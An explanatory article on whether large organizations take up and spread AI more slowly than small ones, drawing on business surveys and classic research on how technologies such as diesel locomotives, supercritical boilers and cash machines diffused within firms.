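# Do Large Organizations Absorb Capable AI More Slowly Than Small Ones?

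## What it means for an organization to absorb AI

An organization absorbs a technology when it starts using the technology, spreads it among its staff and gets more or better output as a result. Companies and public bodies are now absorbing artificial intelligence, especially generative AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and code, summarize documents and answer questions. Most of the useful distinctions come from management and economics research on how organizations absorbed earlier business technologies, from factory planning software to online selling.

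The evidence on size at first seems contradictory. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In the rounds up to early October 2026, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes, against 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50, according to averages calculated by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. People who sell AI often describe the opposite. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that individual developers and young start-ups take up a new product "many months faster" than a large enterprise does. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he described a "huge overhang" between what models could do and what organizations do with them, and blamed it partly on people at large enterprises who do not know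 the technology. Researchers without a commercial interest have reached a similar view of older technologies. Zhu, Kraemer and Xu (2006), in *The Process of Innovation Assimilation by Firms in Different Countries*, attributed large firms' slowness to "structural inertia", meaning the fragmented systems and settled hierarchies that make it harder for them to change how they work.

These accounts are compatible because they describe different things. A company with 40,000 staff can truthfully answer yes to the Census question if a single team uses a chatbot. Amodei is referring to the months of approvals and roll-out before a tool reaches the people who could use it.

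Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but account for 56% of employment, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If AI spreads slowly inside them, its effect on output and jobs will trail well behind what the models can do. Ministries, tax offices and armies are large organizations too, and since no quicker start-up can take over their work, how fast they absorb AI determines how fast public institutions change.

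### First adoption, depth of use, conversion into output

First adoption is the point at which an organization uses a technology anywhere at all. This is a low bar, and how low depends on the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use "in producing goods or services"; it then switched to asking about use in any business function. Allen calculated that the reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159% between the old series and the new one. Factories had not adopted AI that quickly. Most of the increase presumably came from manufacturers' offices that already used AI for marketing or correspondence, which the old question didn't cover.

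Depth of use is how much of an adopting organization's work or workforce uses the technology. A firm can score high on one measure of depth and low on another. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two American business schools, measured weekly active users, messages and the volume of text the model produced, all per employee. Another measure is the number of business functions, such as marketing or purchasing, in which a firm uses AI. Most use is shallow by that measure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from Census data that 57% of the American firms that use AI do so in three functions or fewer.

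The remaining step is to convert use into output, such as more goods sold, faster service, fewer errors or lower costs. Wide use does not guarantee this. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the turn of 2026. About 69% of the firms were using AI, yet 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. That gap is too large to ignore, even though the answers are managers' impressions rather than audited figures and many of the firms had barely begun using AI for part of those three years.

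Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called the gap between buying a technology and using it the assimilation gap, and warned that cumulative purchases can give a false picture of how well a technology is doing. Of the firms they surveyed, 42% had adopted computer-aided software engineering, a family of tools for designing and writing programs, but only 7% used it in at least a quarter of their software projects. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, makes much the same point about AI, where a yes on a questionnaire, a payment to a vendor and a gain in profit are evidence of different things.

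The stages need not come in order. In Zhu, Kraemer and Xu's sequence, a firm evaluates a technology, decides to adopt it and commits resources, then makes it routine. That order suits software a company has to buy and install, but anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Bonney and colleagues also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it in their tasks.

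### Counting firms and counting workers

A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use a technology, so a corner shop counts as much as an airline. An employment-weighted rate is the share of workers employed at firms that use it, so the airline counts thousands of times more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a single survey over the same months to put American adoption at 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment. Allen compares the 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between those two estimates. The other 46 must come from who answered, how the surveys drew their samples and how respondents understood the question.

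Neither rate measures the share of workers who use AI. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, 90 have 10 workers each and 10 have 500 each. When a new AI tool arrives, 20% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones adopt it. Within the firms that adopt it, 60% of workers at the small ones and 15% at the large ones use the tool.

| Invented figures | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
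| Firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Workers | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| Firms that adopt | 18 (20%) | 6 (60%) | 24 (24%) |
| Workers at adopting firms | 180 (20%) | 3,000 (60%) | 3,180 (54%) |
| Workers who use the tool | 108 (12%) | 450 (9%) | 558 (9%) |

The adoption rate is 24% if one counts firms and about 54% if one counts workers, and large firms lead on both counts. But 12% of all small-firm workers use the tool, against 9% of all large-firm workers. Each of these shares is the adoption rate multiplied by depth of use, meaning the share of workers at adopting firms who use the tool. That is 0.20 × 0.60 for small firms and 0.60 × 0.15 for large ones. Large firms adopt three times as often, but small adopters reach four times as large a share of their workers. The two groups would have tied if large adopters had reached 20% of their workers. Large firms also employ 450 of the 558 users, even though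 their workers are less likely to use the tool.

Real data show something like this pattern. Among US public companies, Chatterji and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organizations, but that use per employee was lower in the larger firms that had bought it. Part of such a pattern can be purely arithmetic. Suppose every worker had the same 2% chance of using a tool, whatever the employer's size. A firm of ten would have at least one user about 18% of the time, and a firm of 500 almost always, so large firms would seem far more likely to adopt. Among adopting firms, though, the small ones would seem to use the tool far more deeply, because a single user is 10% of the staff in a firm of ten, while a firm of 500 would average 2%. The bottom row of the table avoids this distortion by counting every worker in a size class,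 whether or not the employer has adopted. The arithmetic applies less directly to the ChatGPT study, which counts purchases of a company account, but Chatterji and colleagues say the effect could be "mechanical or organizational".

### What has to change around the technology

Economists class AI with electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, meaning that it is useful across most of the economy but delivers its full benefit only after its users invent applications for it. The variety of chatbot uses fits that description. In a given week, more than half of the active users whom Chatterji and colleagues observed had the model help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Users also brought it many less common tasks, from tax to market research. No vendor can work out all of these uses in advance for every customer.

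Inventing the applications requires complementary investment, the spending on training, data, software and redesigned work that a new technology needs before it produces a return. An insurer's staff can start drafting letters with a chatbot within days. But to settle claims faster, the insurer may first have to put its claims records in a form the model can read, teach staff when to distrust the model's answers and decide who approves payments.

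An AI agent requires more of an organization than a chatbot does, because it carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. At the insurer, an agent might read the claim, look up the policy in the company's database and issue the payment. To do that, it needs accounts, permissions and limits that a chatbot in a browser window does not. Most of the evidence on depth of use comes from chatbots, so applying it to agents is an extrapolation. In the ChatGPT Enterprise data, which run to March 2026, non-agentic tools produced the overwhelming share of the output.

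### Why size could help or hinder

Large firms can spread the fixed costs of adopting AI over more people. A legal review, a security audit or a link to the customer database costs roughly the same however many people use it, so a $200,000 project comes to $20 per person in a firm of 10,000 and $20,000 per person in a firm of ten. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, build an economic model on this assumption. In the model, large established firms gain market share while AI use is still low, then lose some of it to smaller adopters once use has spread. This result is theoretical, and it should apply more to connecting an agent to a firm's own systems, which has high fixed costs, than to a chatbot subscription, which has almost none.

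Complexity makes AI harder for a large firm to absorb because more things have to change. Five departments can form 10 pairs that might need to agree on something, while fifty can form 1,225. Few of those pairs matter for any one project, but the number that do will usually grow faster than the headcount. In Amodei's account of a sale to a big company, for example, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, and the leaders have to satisfy themselves that a $50 million purchase makes sense. Then they have to explain to people two levels below how 3,000 developers will start using it.

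Fixed costs matter most when a firm decides whether to start using a technology, while complexity matters more in the later stages. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a 2002 survey of 1,857 firms in ten economies about doing business over the internet. They expected size to help firms evaluate and adopt the technology but hinder them in making it routine. In the raw data, larger firms were slightly more likely to evaluate and adopt it. Once the researchers held technical and managerial resources constant, size had no clear effect on evaluation and a negative effect on both adoption and routine use. They interpret this to mean that large firms owe their head start to their resources, and that the remaining effect of size is mostly inertia. But skilled staff and good systems are partly a product of size, so a forecaster who wants to know what large firms will actually do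 should not adjust for them.

### Age, sector and complexity

Size in these studies means headcount or revenue. It usually correlates with other traits, so a simple comparison of large and small firms can't separate the effect of size from theirs.

Age is the clearest case, because large firms tend to be older, yet Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to use AI and older firms were less likely. The start-ups that Amodei describes as quick adopters are small, but they are also new, and many write software. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and most of those are very different from venture-funded software companies, so the Census average for small firms mainly reflects firms unlike those start-ups.

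Sector does not seem to account for the lead of large firms, though it could if they clustered in industries where AI is most useful, such as finance. Across 15 countries, Calvino, Costa and Haerle found in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* that the mix of sectors does not explain why larger firms take up AI and other digital technologies more often. The ChatGPT Enterprise data also show a lead within industries, with companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest.

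Complexity, the number of distinct systems, units and rules that a change has to pass through, is harder to separate from size because surveys rarely measure it. A chain of 2,000 near-identical coffee shops may be a larger but simpler organization than a single hospital. The nearest thing to a test again comes from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded how widely each firm's operations were spread across the world. On its own, that spread made no clear difference at any stage. Wider spread was associated with more routine use of the technology only in firms whose computer systems were already well connected, and that result was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

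## Which firms start using AI first

Large firms usually take up a new technology before small ones, and AI has followed that pattern, except that American firms with fewer than five workers are now slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen. Economists offer three main explanations: large firms spread setup costs over more workers, have more teams that might try a new technology, and often already have the staff and systems it needs. A lead due to setup costs should shrink as AI gets cheaper to install, but a lead due to having more teams can last for years and is a poor measure of how many people use AI.

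### Setup costs and the break-even size

Suppose an AI tool costs F dollars to set up, whatever the size of the firm, and then earns b dollars a year for each worker. A firm with n workers recovers the setup cost within a year if n is at least F/b. If F is $200,000 and b is $1,000, the firm needs 200 workers, or 67 if it can wait three years. The threshold also falls as better models raise b. If b rose to $4,000, a firm would need only 50 workers to recover the same setup cost within a year.

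Economists used this reasoning long before AI. Jensen (2002), in *Multiplant Firms and Innovation Diffusion*, describes two versions. In David's 1969 model, a new process costs more to install but saves labor, so firms with more output save more by switching. Smaller firms follow as wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Davies assumed in 1979 that a firm adopts a new process once it expects to earn back the cost within some maximum period. Large firms meet this condition first because their profits are higher.

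The threshold does not apply to chatbot subscriptions, because firms buy them by the seat. If a seat costs $300 a year and its user gains $1,000 a year, the seat pays for itself in under four months, whether the firm has two employees or 20,000. Firm size should therefore matter little.

Some evidence fits the idea that setup costs hold back smaller firms. In the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey of executives, Allen found that use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was about equally common in every size class except the largest. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) covers more than 2,000 small and medium-sized businesses in 12 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Most used off-the-shelf AI products, which are cheap to start with, and only some were experimenting with tailored applications such as agents. The sample was not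 representative, so it can't give a reliable rate for small businesses in general. The largest firms still led in language models, where setup costs are low, so something else must be helping them.

### More teams, more chances to start

Which firms start first depends partly on how many workers and teams they have, since a firm with more of either is more likely to include at least one AI user. If a firm has k units, such as departments or branches, and each independently has a probability p of starting to use AI in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, that chance is 5% for a firm with one unit, 23% for a firm with five and 64% for a firm with twenty.

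This makes it hard to say what counts as quick for a large firm. Rose and Joskow (1988), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, quote a strict test from the economist Edwin Mansfield. Large firms count as more progressive only if their lead is greater than one would expect if they behaved like collections of small independent firms.

Large American firms use AI far less often than they would if they were collections of small firms deciding independently. In the Census averages up to early October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four workers used AI, compared with 40.7% of firms with 250 or more. If two of the smallest firms decided independently, the chance that at least one used AI would be about 41% (1 − 0.767² = 0.41). A firm with 250 workers has enough people to staff about sixty of those small firms, but large firms are only about as likely to report using AI as a pair of them would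 be.

The comparison is unfair to large firms for two reasons. One person answers the Census questionnaire for the whole company, and that person may not know about a chatbot in one branch or may not think it worth reporting. A company's units also don't decide independently, since head office can ban or license a tool for all of them at once. Still, large firms lead in first adoption by much less than their number of chances to adopt would predict.

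### Skills and systems already in place

A firm with its own programmers, lawyers and well-kept data can start sooner than one that has to hire or buy them. Calvino and colleagues identified education, computing skills and earlier digitalization as critical for adopting AI and other advanced technologies, which tend to build on simpler ones. Large firms have more of all of these on average. According to Human Resources Director's *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (2026), the obstacles to AI adoption in the OECD's outlook report of November 2026 included lack of in-house expertise, the cost of implementation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems.

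Large firms can also bear mistakes more easily. Rose and Joskow point out that one badly performing power station can ruin the finances of a company that owns three, but hardly changes the costs of a company that owns dozens. The same should hold for a failed AI project.

These advantages are so closely correlated with size that researchers struggle to separate the two. For example, American public companies that had built up more intangible capital per employee by 2021 were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later, but they also tended to be larger.

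### What power companies did

Rose and Joskow's study is one of the cleanest attempts to separate large firms' willingness to adopt a technology from their number of opportunities to do so. They chose American electric utilities, most of which were local monopolies, so that competition would not distort the results. They followed 144 utilities from 1950 to 1980 through two advances in steam-powered generation. The first, from 1953, ran boilers at about 2,400 pounds per square inch. The second, from 1957, went above 3,206 pounds per square inch, the "supercritical" range in which water turns directly into dry steam. Both were expected to save fuel, but not enough to justify scrapping a working plant, so a utility had a choice about adopting them only when it needed new capacity.

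Large utilities need new capacity more often than small ones. Rose and Joskow give the example of two utilities, one of 1,000 megawatts and one of 100, both growing by 10% a year and both determined to use the new technology at the first opportunity. If plants come in units of 100 megawatts, the large utility builds one next year and the small one may not build for ten years. Comparing only their adoption dates would make the large one look a decade more innovative.

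To remove this effect, the researchers classified each year of each utility's history by whether the utility built a plant with the new technology, built one with the old technology, or built nothing. They then estimated the probability that a utility chose the new technology in a year when it built a plant, taking into account its size, fuel costs and ownership.

For the 2,400-pound boilers, the correction halved the estimated effect of size. Larger utilities still adopted faster when they had an opportunity, but about half of their apparent lead came from having more opportunities. For supercritical plants, the correction changed the size effect by only 10 to 20%. That estimate is less reliable because only 39 of the 144 utilities ever adopted supercritical plants, compared with 93 for the 2,400-pound boilers. For both technologies, the advantage of size peaked at around 8,500 to 10,000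 megawatts, while the average utility had 1,900. Among the few utilities above the peak, further growth lowered the probability of early adoption.

City-owned and cooperative utilities were also less likely than investor-owned ones to choose the 2,400-pound boilers, once Rose and Joskow had allowed for how often each utility built. Most of this difference did not appear in the uncorrected models, probably because publicly owned utilities were also smaller and the inflated size effect absorbed it. The supercritical data were too sparse to show a clear effect of ownership. Rose and Joskow suggest that public and cooperative utilities had goals other than profit and took less part in research. The industry's research institute included 37% of municipal utilities and 73% of investor-owned ones.

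Early adopters did not always benefit. By the mid-1970s supercritical plants had proved unreliable and expensive to maintain, and utilities almost stopped ordering them. The larger companies that had adopted them first bore most of the cost of discovering these problems.

How well the result applies to AI depends on the kind of AI. Any firm can subscribe to a chatbot at any time, so differences in opportunity should matter little for chatbots. They should matter more for AI that a firm can sensibly add only when replacing a claims system or renewing a ten-year software contract, because a large firm has more such systems and so replaces one more often.

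### When the smaller firm goes first

The pattern in power generation does not hold in every industry. Rose and Joskow cite Oster's 1982 finding that large American steel companies were slower than small ones to install the basic oxygen furnace, which made steel faster. They also cite a 1987 study that found no clear effect of size on when grocery stores bought optical scanners.

In Jensen's model, either a large or a small firm can be the first to adopt a new technology. The large firm has two plants and its small competitor has one. Both agree on the probability that the technology will work. Converting a plant is free, but the plant has to shut for a period while its owner learns whether the technology works. A firm that waited learns the result at the same time without having shut a plant, so each firm would rather the other went first.

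A firm will be willing to go first if its probability of success is greater than the profit it loses during the trial divided by its gain from success. The firm with the lower ratio is more likely to lead. The large firm has more to gain because it can convert two plants. Its loss during the trial depends on how much the plants rely on each other. If they share warehouses, delivery routes or spare parts, shutting one also raises the costs of the other.

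| Invented figures | Plants run separately | Plants share large savings |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm: profit lost in trial | 40 | 100 |
| Large firm: gain if it works | 160 | 160 |
| Large firm: lowest probability worth a trial | 25% | 62.5% |
| Small firm: profit lost in trial | 55 | 55 |
| Small firm: gain if it works | 100 | 100 |
| Small firm: lowest probability worth a trial | 55% | 55% |
| Likelier to go first | Large firm | Small firm |

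In the first column, only the large firm adopts a technology with a 40% chance of working. In the second, only the small firm adopts one with a 60% chance, while the large firm waits to see what happens. When the chance is above both firms' thresholds, either may adopt first. Jensen proves that the small firm can be more likely to adopt first only if the savings from running several plants together are substantial.

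Jensen was writing about factories, and most firms can try a chatbot without shutting anything down. The model fits better where a trial disrupts work that other departments depend on. A bank that tests an AI agent on its payments desk risks disrupting every branch, so it may prefer to let a smaller bank try the agent first.

### Rates by size in 2025 and 2026

Large firms are clearly ahead in the current figures. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of all American firms used AI (32% weighted by employment), while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the rate among very large firms in information, professional services and finance at 50 to 60%. The national rate has since risen, from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

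Willison averaged the six survey rounds up to that date for each size class:

| Workers in the firm | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms, those with up to four workers, now lead slightly larger ones in AI use, by 2.2 points over firms with five to nine workers and 1.2 points over those with ten to nineteen. Willison gives no margins of error for these averages, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but Census researchers had already described the pattern as J-shaped. The smallest firms seem to have caught up recently. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to early May 2026, fewer than 20% of them used AI, and the rate had risen significantly only among firms with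 20 or more workers.

Cheap subscriptions probably explain some of this, since a sole trader can buy one without anyone's approval. Age probably matters too, because very small firms are more often new, and newer firms use AI more. Surveys may also miss less AI use in very small firms, where the person answering is often the one using the tool.

Official figures from other rich countries show a wider gap. According to the OECD (2026), 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI in 2025. Among all firms, the share rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), published by ICSB, an international small-business association, reports that between 2023 and 2025 AI use rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones. The gap grew from about 23 percentage points to 35, but large firms went from being more than four times as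 likely as small firms to use AI to about three times as likely. Small firms' 2025 rate was still well below large firms' 2023 rate.

Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, counts a business as an AI adopter if it pays an AI company. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in September 2026, and that small firms lagged here too. Industry mattered much more than size, and adoption was far higher in software, publishing and finance than in construction and restaurants. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, and its records miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Small firms may rely on both more heavily than large firms do, in which case payment data exaggerate their lag.

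### Large public companies and ChatGPT Enterprise

The most detailed evidence on large firms comes from OpenAI's own customer accounts. In an August 2026 study, Chatterji and colleagues matched companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise to the financial records of US public companies. The median buyer had about $2.3 billion in 2024 revenue and 2,934 workers, compared with $210 million and 424 workers for the median non-buyer.

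Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt AI, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The gap for the top 5% grew to 11.3 points when the researchers ranked each company only against others in its industry in the same year. These gaps are large given that the data included only 417 public companies with matched usage records, against 11,784 non-adopters. The true gaps may be larger, because the researchers kept only a random sample of the matched buyers to protect commercially sensitive information. This lowers the adoption rates in the data and the gaps between them.

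The study covers only OpenAI's product, so a company whose entire staff uses Anthropic's Claude counts as a non-adopter. This is no longer rare, since FRED Blog reports that by October 2026 more of Ramp's customers were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. The study understates large companies' lead in adopting AI generally if they also buy more from OpenAI's competitors, and overstates it if they merely prefer OpenAI. The sample leaves out private companies, and even a small public company is large by American business standards, so the results don't show whether a private firm of 300 people starts sooner than one of 30. Large companies lead only in buying the product, since the larger buyers used it less per employee.

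### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. The Census Bureau's figure is 18% of firms, while the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted figure is 78%. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals, found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption by firms differ by more than a factor of ten.

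Allen suspects that most of the difference comes from who is in the sample and what the survey counts. Firms with 250 or more workers made up 2% of the responses to the Census survey and 27% of those to the Atlanta survey. Samples and weighting can't explain the whole gap, though. Large firms employ 56% of workers, so even if all of them used AI, half of the workers at smaller firms would also have to be at firms that use it for the total to reach 78%. The Census rates for smaller firms are far below half.

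So respondents to the two surveys must mean different things by "yes". Allen thinks Census respondents may still have substantial use in mind because the survey asked an older, narrower question for two years. The Atlanta executives were apparently readier to count light use. Asked how much they themselves used AI in a typical week, they most often answered up to one hour. Allen adds that senior managers may feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In the Census survey, 10 to 11% of respondents answered that they did not know, and only about a tenth of the businesses the bureau contacted for its AI supplement replied.

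The Census figures are probably too low. In the same supplement, firms employing 41% of workers reported that their staff used AI in their tasks. But when workers were asked directly, 41% said they used generative AI at work. Both figures can be right only if everyone at those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The surveys cover slightly different populations and periods, but it is much more likely that many firms don't know their staff use AI.

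This undercount would distort comparisons between large and small firms if it varies with size, and it could do so in either direction. A manager in a large company is less likely to know what every team is doing, which would hide some use. But Allen also notes that a large firm, with more people and operations, is more likely to qualify for a "yes", even if AI matters little to its business.

### The 2025 dip and the new question

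In September 2025, a drop in the Census figures led to reports that big companies were giving up on AI. In the Fortune article *'Human skills' are at a premium again*, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote that the share of firms with more than 250 workers that used AI, averaged over six Census surveys, had fallen from a peak of 14% earlier in the year to 12% by late summer.

The two-point fall is too small, given how few firms of that size responded, to establish a general retreat from AI. In late 2025 the survey received about 20,000 responses per round, of which some 440 came from those firms. A single round's estimate near 13% therefore has a margin of error of about three points either way. Averaging six rounds narrows that to a little over one point, before allowing for the survey's weighting. Some of those firms may really have stopped using AI to produce goods or services, but AI use across all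 firms was still 68% higher that September than a year earlier.

The Census Bureau broadened its question on 17 November 2025, so we can't know how the old series would have continued. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), a text version of Allen's charts, the overall rate rises from about 10% at the end of the old series to about 18% at the start of the new one. Size also matters more in the new series. The rate now climbs more steadily with size from 50 workers up, whereas under the old question only firms with 250 or more workers stood out and the other size classes had similar rates. Part of the change is probably because large firms have many functions outside production, such as legal work and recruitment, and AI use in any one of them now counts.

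Since the change, Willison's averages for firms with 250 or more workers have risen consistently, from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. The October figures are the last under that wording. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison hopes the note will prevent confusion, but a respondent who misses it could easily answer no.

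## How far AI spreads inside a firm after first use

Large firms usually start using a new technology before small ones, but most researchers who have looked inside firms found that large firms then spread it more slowly. They studied diesel locomotives, steel casting, checkout scanners and cash machines, though the effect of size is weak in some of the studies. Similarly, among public companies that buy ChatGPT, the larger the company, the smaller the share of its staff who use it. Organizational slowness probably explains some of that gap, but large companies may also employ more people whose jobs a chatbot can do little for, and the existing data do not separate the two causes.

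### The S-curve

Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, set out what became the standard model of how a technology spreads inside a firm that has begun to use it. Suppose a railroad is replacing steam locomotives with diesels, and m is the share of the replacement it has finished. Each year it fills some fraction of the places that still need a diesel. Mansfield argued that this fraction grows with experience, because experience makes the purchase seem less risky. In the simplest version the fraction is βm, where β measures how quickly the firm moves, so the converted share changes at the rate

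dm/dt = βm(1 − m).

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve, m(t) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + βt)), where t is time in years and a sets the starting date. AI spreads slowly at first because the firm has little experience, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again at the end because few places remain for it to spread to.

Economists often summarize a firm's speed by the time it takes to get from 10% to 90%. The curve can be rewritten as ln(m/(1 − m)) = a + βt. The left side rises from about −2.2 when m is 10% to +2.2 when m is 90%, so the firm needs about 4.4/β years.

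A large firm with a β of 0.5 takes 8.8 years to go from 10% to 90%, and a small firm with a β of 1.5 takes 2.9. Mansfield counted a railroad as having begun once 10% of its locomotives were diesels. Suppose the large firm begins, by that definition, a year before the small one.

| Years after the large firm begins | Large firm, share converted | Small firm, share converted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
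| 1 | 15% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 23% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 69% |
| 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 9 | 91% | almost 100% |

The small firm overtakes the large one a year and a half after the large firm starts, and only six months after starting itself. In general, the time to overtake, counted from the large firm's start, is the head start multiplied by the small firm's β and divided by the difference between the two βs, here 1 × 1.5/(1.5 − 0.5). The large firm would have needed a head start of almost six years to reach 90% first. A survey of both firms in the first year would show the large firm ahead in every respect, but one two years later would show it far behind on depth of use.

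### Diesel locomotives

The invented βs are close to what Mansfield found. He picked 30 large American railroads at random and counted the years each took to go from 10% to 90% diesel, measured by locomotives owned. The average was nine years, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5. Six railroads took three or four years, and three took 14 or more. The railroads differed less, though still considerably, when he measured how much freight work the diesels did.

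Mansfield expected small railroads to convert from steam to diesel faster because running both side by side is expensive in a small system, a small railroad needs less money in total to convert, and its managers may decide more quickly. He estimated that larger railroads were slower, after allowing for the profitability of diesels, the date each railroad began using them and its liquidity. But the coefficient on size was −0.0028 with a standard error of 0.0023. If size made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate at least that far from zero in about a quarter of samples. Mansfield's conclusion that the speed of conversion was inversely related to size is therefore firmer than the evidence allows.

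The effect of waiting was much clearer, with an estimate six times its standard error. Railroads that began later converted faster, and Mansfield thought this was because they knew more about what diesels could do by the time they started. His later survey of the field, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes the same tendency among firms in general and among countries.

Large firms tend to start earlier than small ones, so they have to learn things that later firms can pick up from them. This would make large firms look slow even if size itself had no effect. A fair test has to compare firms that started at about the same time or adjust for the difference in starting dates, as Mansfield did.

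### Steel, data networks and grocery scanners

Later researchers applied Mansfield's approach to other technologies. Fuentelsaz, Gomez and Polo (2003) reviewed this work in *Intrafirm diffusion of new technologies* and found that technologies spread more slowly inside larger firms in nearly every study that tested the effect of size. Schenk found this in 1974 with data from 19 steel plants introducing continuous casting, in which molten steel solidifies directly into slabs, and Globerman found it in 1976 with a new kind of papermaking press. By the reviewers' account, Antonelli (1985), in *The diffusion of an organizational innovation*, also found slower spread in larger firms, in a study of multinationals linking their offices with international data networks. Spread was faster in that study when the company had a centralized structure or had developed the innovation itself.

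*Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1992) comes closest to showing the whole pattern in one industry. The study followed 63 grocery chains in 32 large American cities, month by month, as they installed optical scanners at their checkouts. Chains with a larger share of the local market started sooner but then took longer to equip the rest of their stores. Chains that started after their competitors spread the scanners faster, as railroads that adopted diesels late had done.

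Market share differs from size, since a national chain may have only a few stores in a given city. According to Fuentelsaz and colleagues, the grocery study also found that larger firms were slower and that chains with larger stores were faster. A chain with many stores has to repeat the installation many times, but each installation pays for itself sooner in a big store.

The agreement among these studies is some evidence for their findings because they cover very different technologies. But most of them use the same model, borrowed from Mansfield, and share any flaws in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would provide.

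### Cash machines in Spanish savings banks

Fuentelsaz and colleagues also ran their own study of cash machines in Spanish savings banks from 1981 to 1998, when the number of machines grew from 169 to 20,244. Mergers had reduced the number of banks to 50 by 1998, and the researchers treated banks that merged as a single bank from the start. They let each bank's ceiling, the number of machines it could eventually use, rise with its deposits.

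The banks took from two years to more than 17 to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Of the 47 banks for which the researchers could estimate this time, 11 took five years or less, 24 took six to ten, and 12 took longer.

To find out why, they first estimated a speed for each bank and related it to the bank's characteristics. Larger banks were slower, and this estimate was more than three times its standard error. The result may be partly an artifact, because in their equation the speed, b, multiplies the number of machines rather than the share of its ceiling a bank has reached. If N is the ceiling, the speed measured in shares is β = bN. A bank with room for 1,000 machines would therefore have a b only one-hundredth as large as a bank with room for 10, even if both went from 10% to 90% in the same time. Unless the researchers rescaled the counts first, some of the apparent slowness of large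 banks comes from the units.

Their other method, a survival model, avoids this problem. It estimates the chance that a bank still short of 90% would reach it in a given year. A bank one standard deviation larger than another had a 38% lower chance. This effect is sizable but significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Each extra year a bank had waited before installing its first machine raised its chance by 57%.

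Banks with more employees per branch spread cash machines faster, but banks with more total assets spread them more slowly. Among banks with equally big branches, the one with more assets usually has more branches. The evidence on cash machines and grocery scanners therefore suggests that large organizations are slow mainly because they have many separate places to change. This fits the idea that complexity, rather than headcount, holds large firms back.

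### Slow firms and firms with a lower ceiling

Most firms in an industry may have a technology but do little with it. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools, which cut and shape metal by following a program, in British engineering firms. Many years after the tools first appeared, most firms could be using them while the tools still made only a small part of the industry's output. Throughout the process, the tools' spread within firms lagged behind their spread between firms, so the share of firms with the tools was a poor guide to how much the industry used them.

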